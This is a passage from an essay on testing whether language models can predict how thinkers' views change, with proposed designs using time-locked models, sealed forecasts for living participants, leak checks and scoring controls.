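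The training text may also end too late for the thinker. Jefferson died in 1826, so a model trained on text up to 1913 has learned from almost a century of later writing, including the arguments over abolition and the Civil War. To model Jefferson with more time to think but only the knowledge of his day, a developer would have to end the training text in the 1820s at the latest. Most of the text that Luo and colleagues collected is from the nineteenth century, so stopping that early would leave much less to train on. A model of Kant would also need a corpus in German. Developers are starting to cover other languages; *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918.

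Breen thinks asking a chatbot, even a vintage one, about Lincoln's private reasoning will only produce historical fiction. He suggests using a model fine-tuned on an author's writing to explore the author's "mental furniture", such as the authorities he cites and the connections he takes for granted. This could help someone else extrapolate the author's views by showing which objections he would have understood, but it doesn't establish how he would have answered them.

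### Testing predictions on thinkers who changed their minds

None of the studies above compares predictions of a thinker's considered views with what that thinker later concluded. A test could use past cases, since some thinkers reversed themselves in print.

1. Choose a date, and choose thinkers by a rule that ignores what they did later, such as everyone who published in certain journals that year.
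2. Collect what each of them had written by then, using first editions.
3. Train a model on general text from before the date, then fine-tune a copy on each thinker's work.
4. Have each copy give a probability that the thinker will abandon each stated view within twenty years, and say what will replace it.
5. Compare the forecasts with the thinkers' later work, and with forecasts from the no-change baseline and from people who read the same texts without knowing how the careers went.

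The rule in the first step keeps researchers from picking only famous reversals, like Frank Jackson's, which would reward a system that predicts a reversal for everyone. The rule also means they need many thinkers. If only 2 out of 20 changed their minds, someone who picked two names at random would include at least one of those 2 thinkers 19% of the time.

The most obvious danger is that later text leaks in with the early work. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps and publishers' details, and an edition of a philosopher's early papers might have an introduction saying that he later recanted. Researchers should test for leaks by asking the model about facts that nobody could infer from the early work, such as the title of the thinker's next book. Checking whether the model assigns the later view a high probability isn't enough, because a good predictor would do so without a leak.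 Underwood and colleagues used a similar check for *Chronologic* when they removed obscure names from passages and asked four modern models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

That result suggests testing the strongest modern models on little-known thinkers, which would avoid relying on weaker time-locked models. But a model that has never read a minor philosopher of 1982 may still have learned that most of his colleagues later changed their minds, and predict that he did too. Time-locked models avoid this problem, and *Wieszcz-XIX* describes a family of them with a cutoff for every year from 1999 to 2024. Even the earliest of these cutoffs is too late for Jackson's reversal, and the later ones leave few years in which to observe one.

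A philosopher's views can also change over a career for reasons other than reflection. Over twenty years, he meets new arguments, but he also changes jobs, makes friends and learns what editors will publish. If he reverses his stated view to please editors, the test will count the new one as the right answer. A system that correctly predicted what he would have concluded from the arguments alone could then score badly.

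### Sealing predictions about living thinkers

Researchers can control the procedure if the thinkers are alive.

1. Ask the participants about questions they are still willing to think about, twice, a week apart, to see how steady their answers are.
2. Write down what they will read, in what order, for how many hours, and with whom they will discuss it.
3. Give the system each participant's writings and the procedure, and have it assign a probability to each conclusion that the participant might reach.
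4. Seal the predictions by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone alters the file.
5. Have a random half of the participants follow the procedure without seeing the predictions, while the others go about their normal work as a comparison group. Vary the order of the readings within the first group.
6. Collect everyone's conclusions in private, so that they have less reason to pander, and then open the file.

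Comparing people who read in different orders shows how much order affected the outcome across the group, but not for any one person, since nobody can go through the month twice. For the same reason, one result can't show whether a 70% forecast about Lisle was right. Researchers would need to collect many 70% forecasts and check whether about 70% of them came true.

The scoring should separate a model's knowledge of the participants from its tendency to predict its own positions. Suppose 30 views change, 20 towards the model's default position and 10 away from it. A model that always predicts movement towards its default will get the direction right two times out of three without knowing anything about the participants. Researchers should therefore record the default in advance and report results for the 10 changes away from it separately. They should also require answers that rule something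 out, because vague ones, like the imitation Dennett's on free will, would fit almost any conclusion.

The hardest problem is choosing the procedure for reflection. Whoever picks the readings can steer the outcome, and the system's developers could pick arguments whose effects the system already predicts well. Having independent organizers choose the readings, or letting participants choose some themselves, would reduce this problem. The result would still apply to only one procedure, since a system that can predict how a person's views change after a month of reading may be unable to predict how they change after a year of arguing with colleagues.

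Participants may also behave differently because they know about the forecast. Some will try to surprise the AI, and others will want to look consistent. If they use a chatbot while they reflect, it may nudge them towards the same default positions that shaped the prediction, which would make the prediction look more accurate than it was. Forbidding chatbots would remove that influence, but it would also make the month less like how many people now think things through.

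Most of the volunteers would probably be used to changing their minds in front of others. If a model predicted their views well, that would be only weak evidence that it could predict Jefferson's, since language models learn from far more text by people like the volunteers than by people like him.
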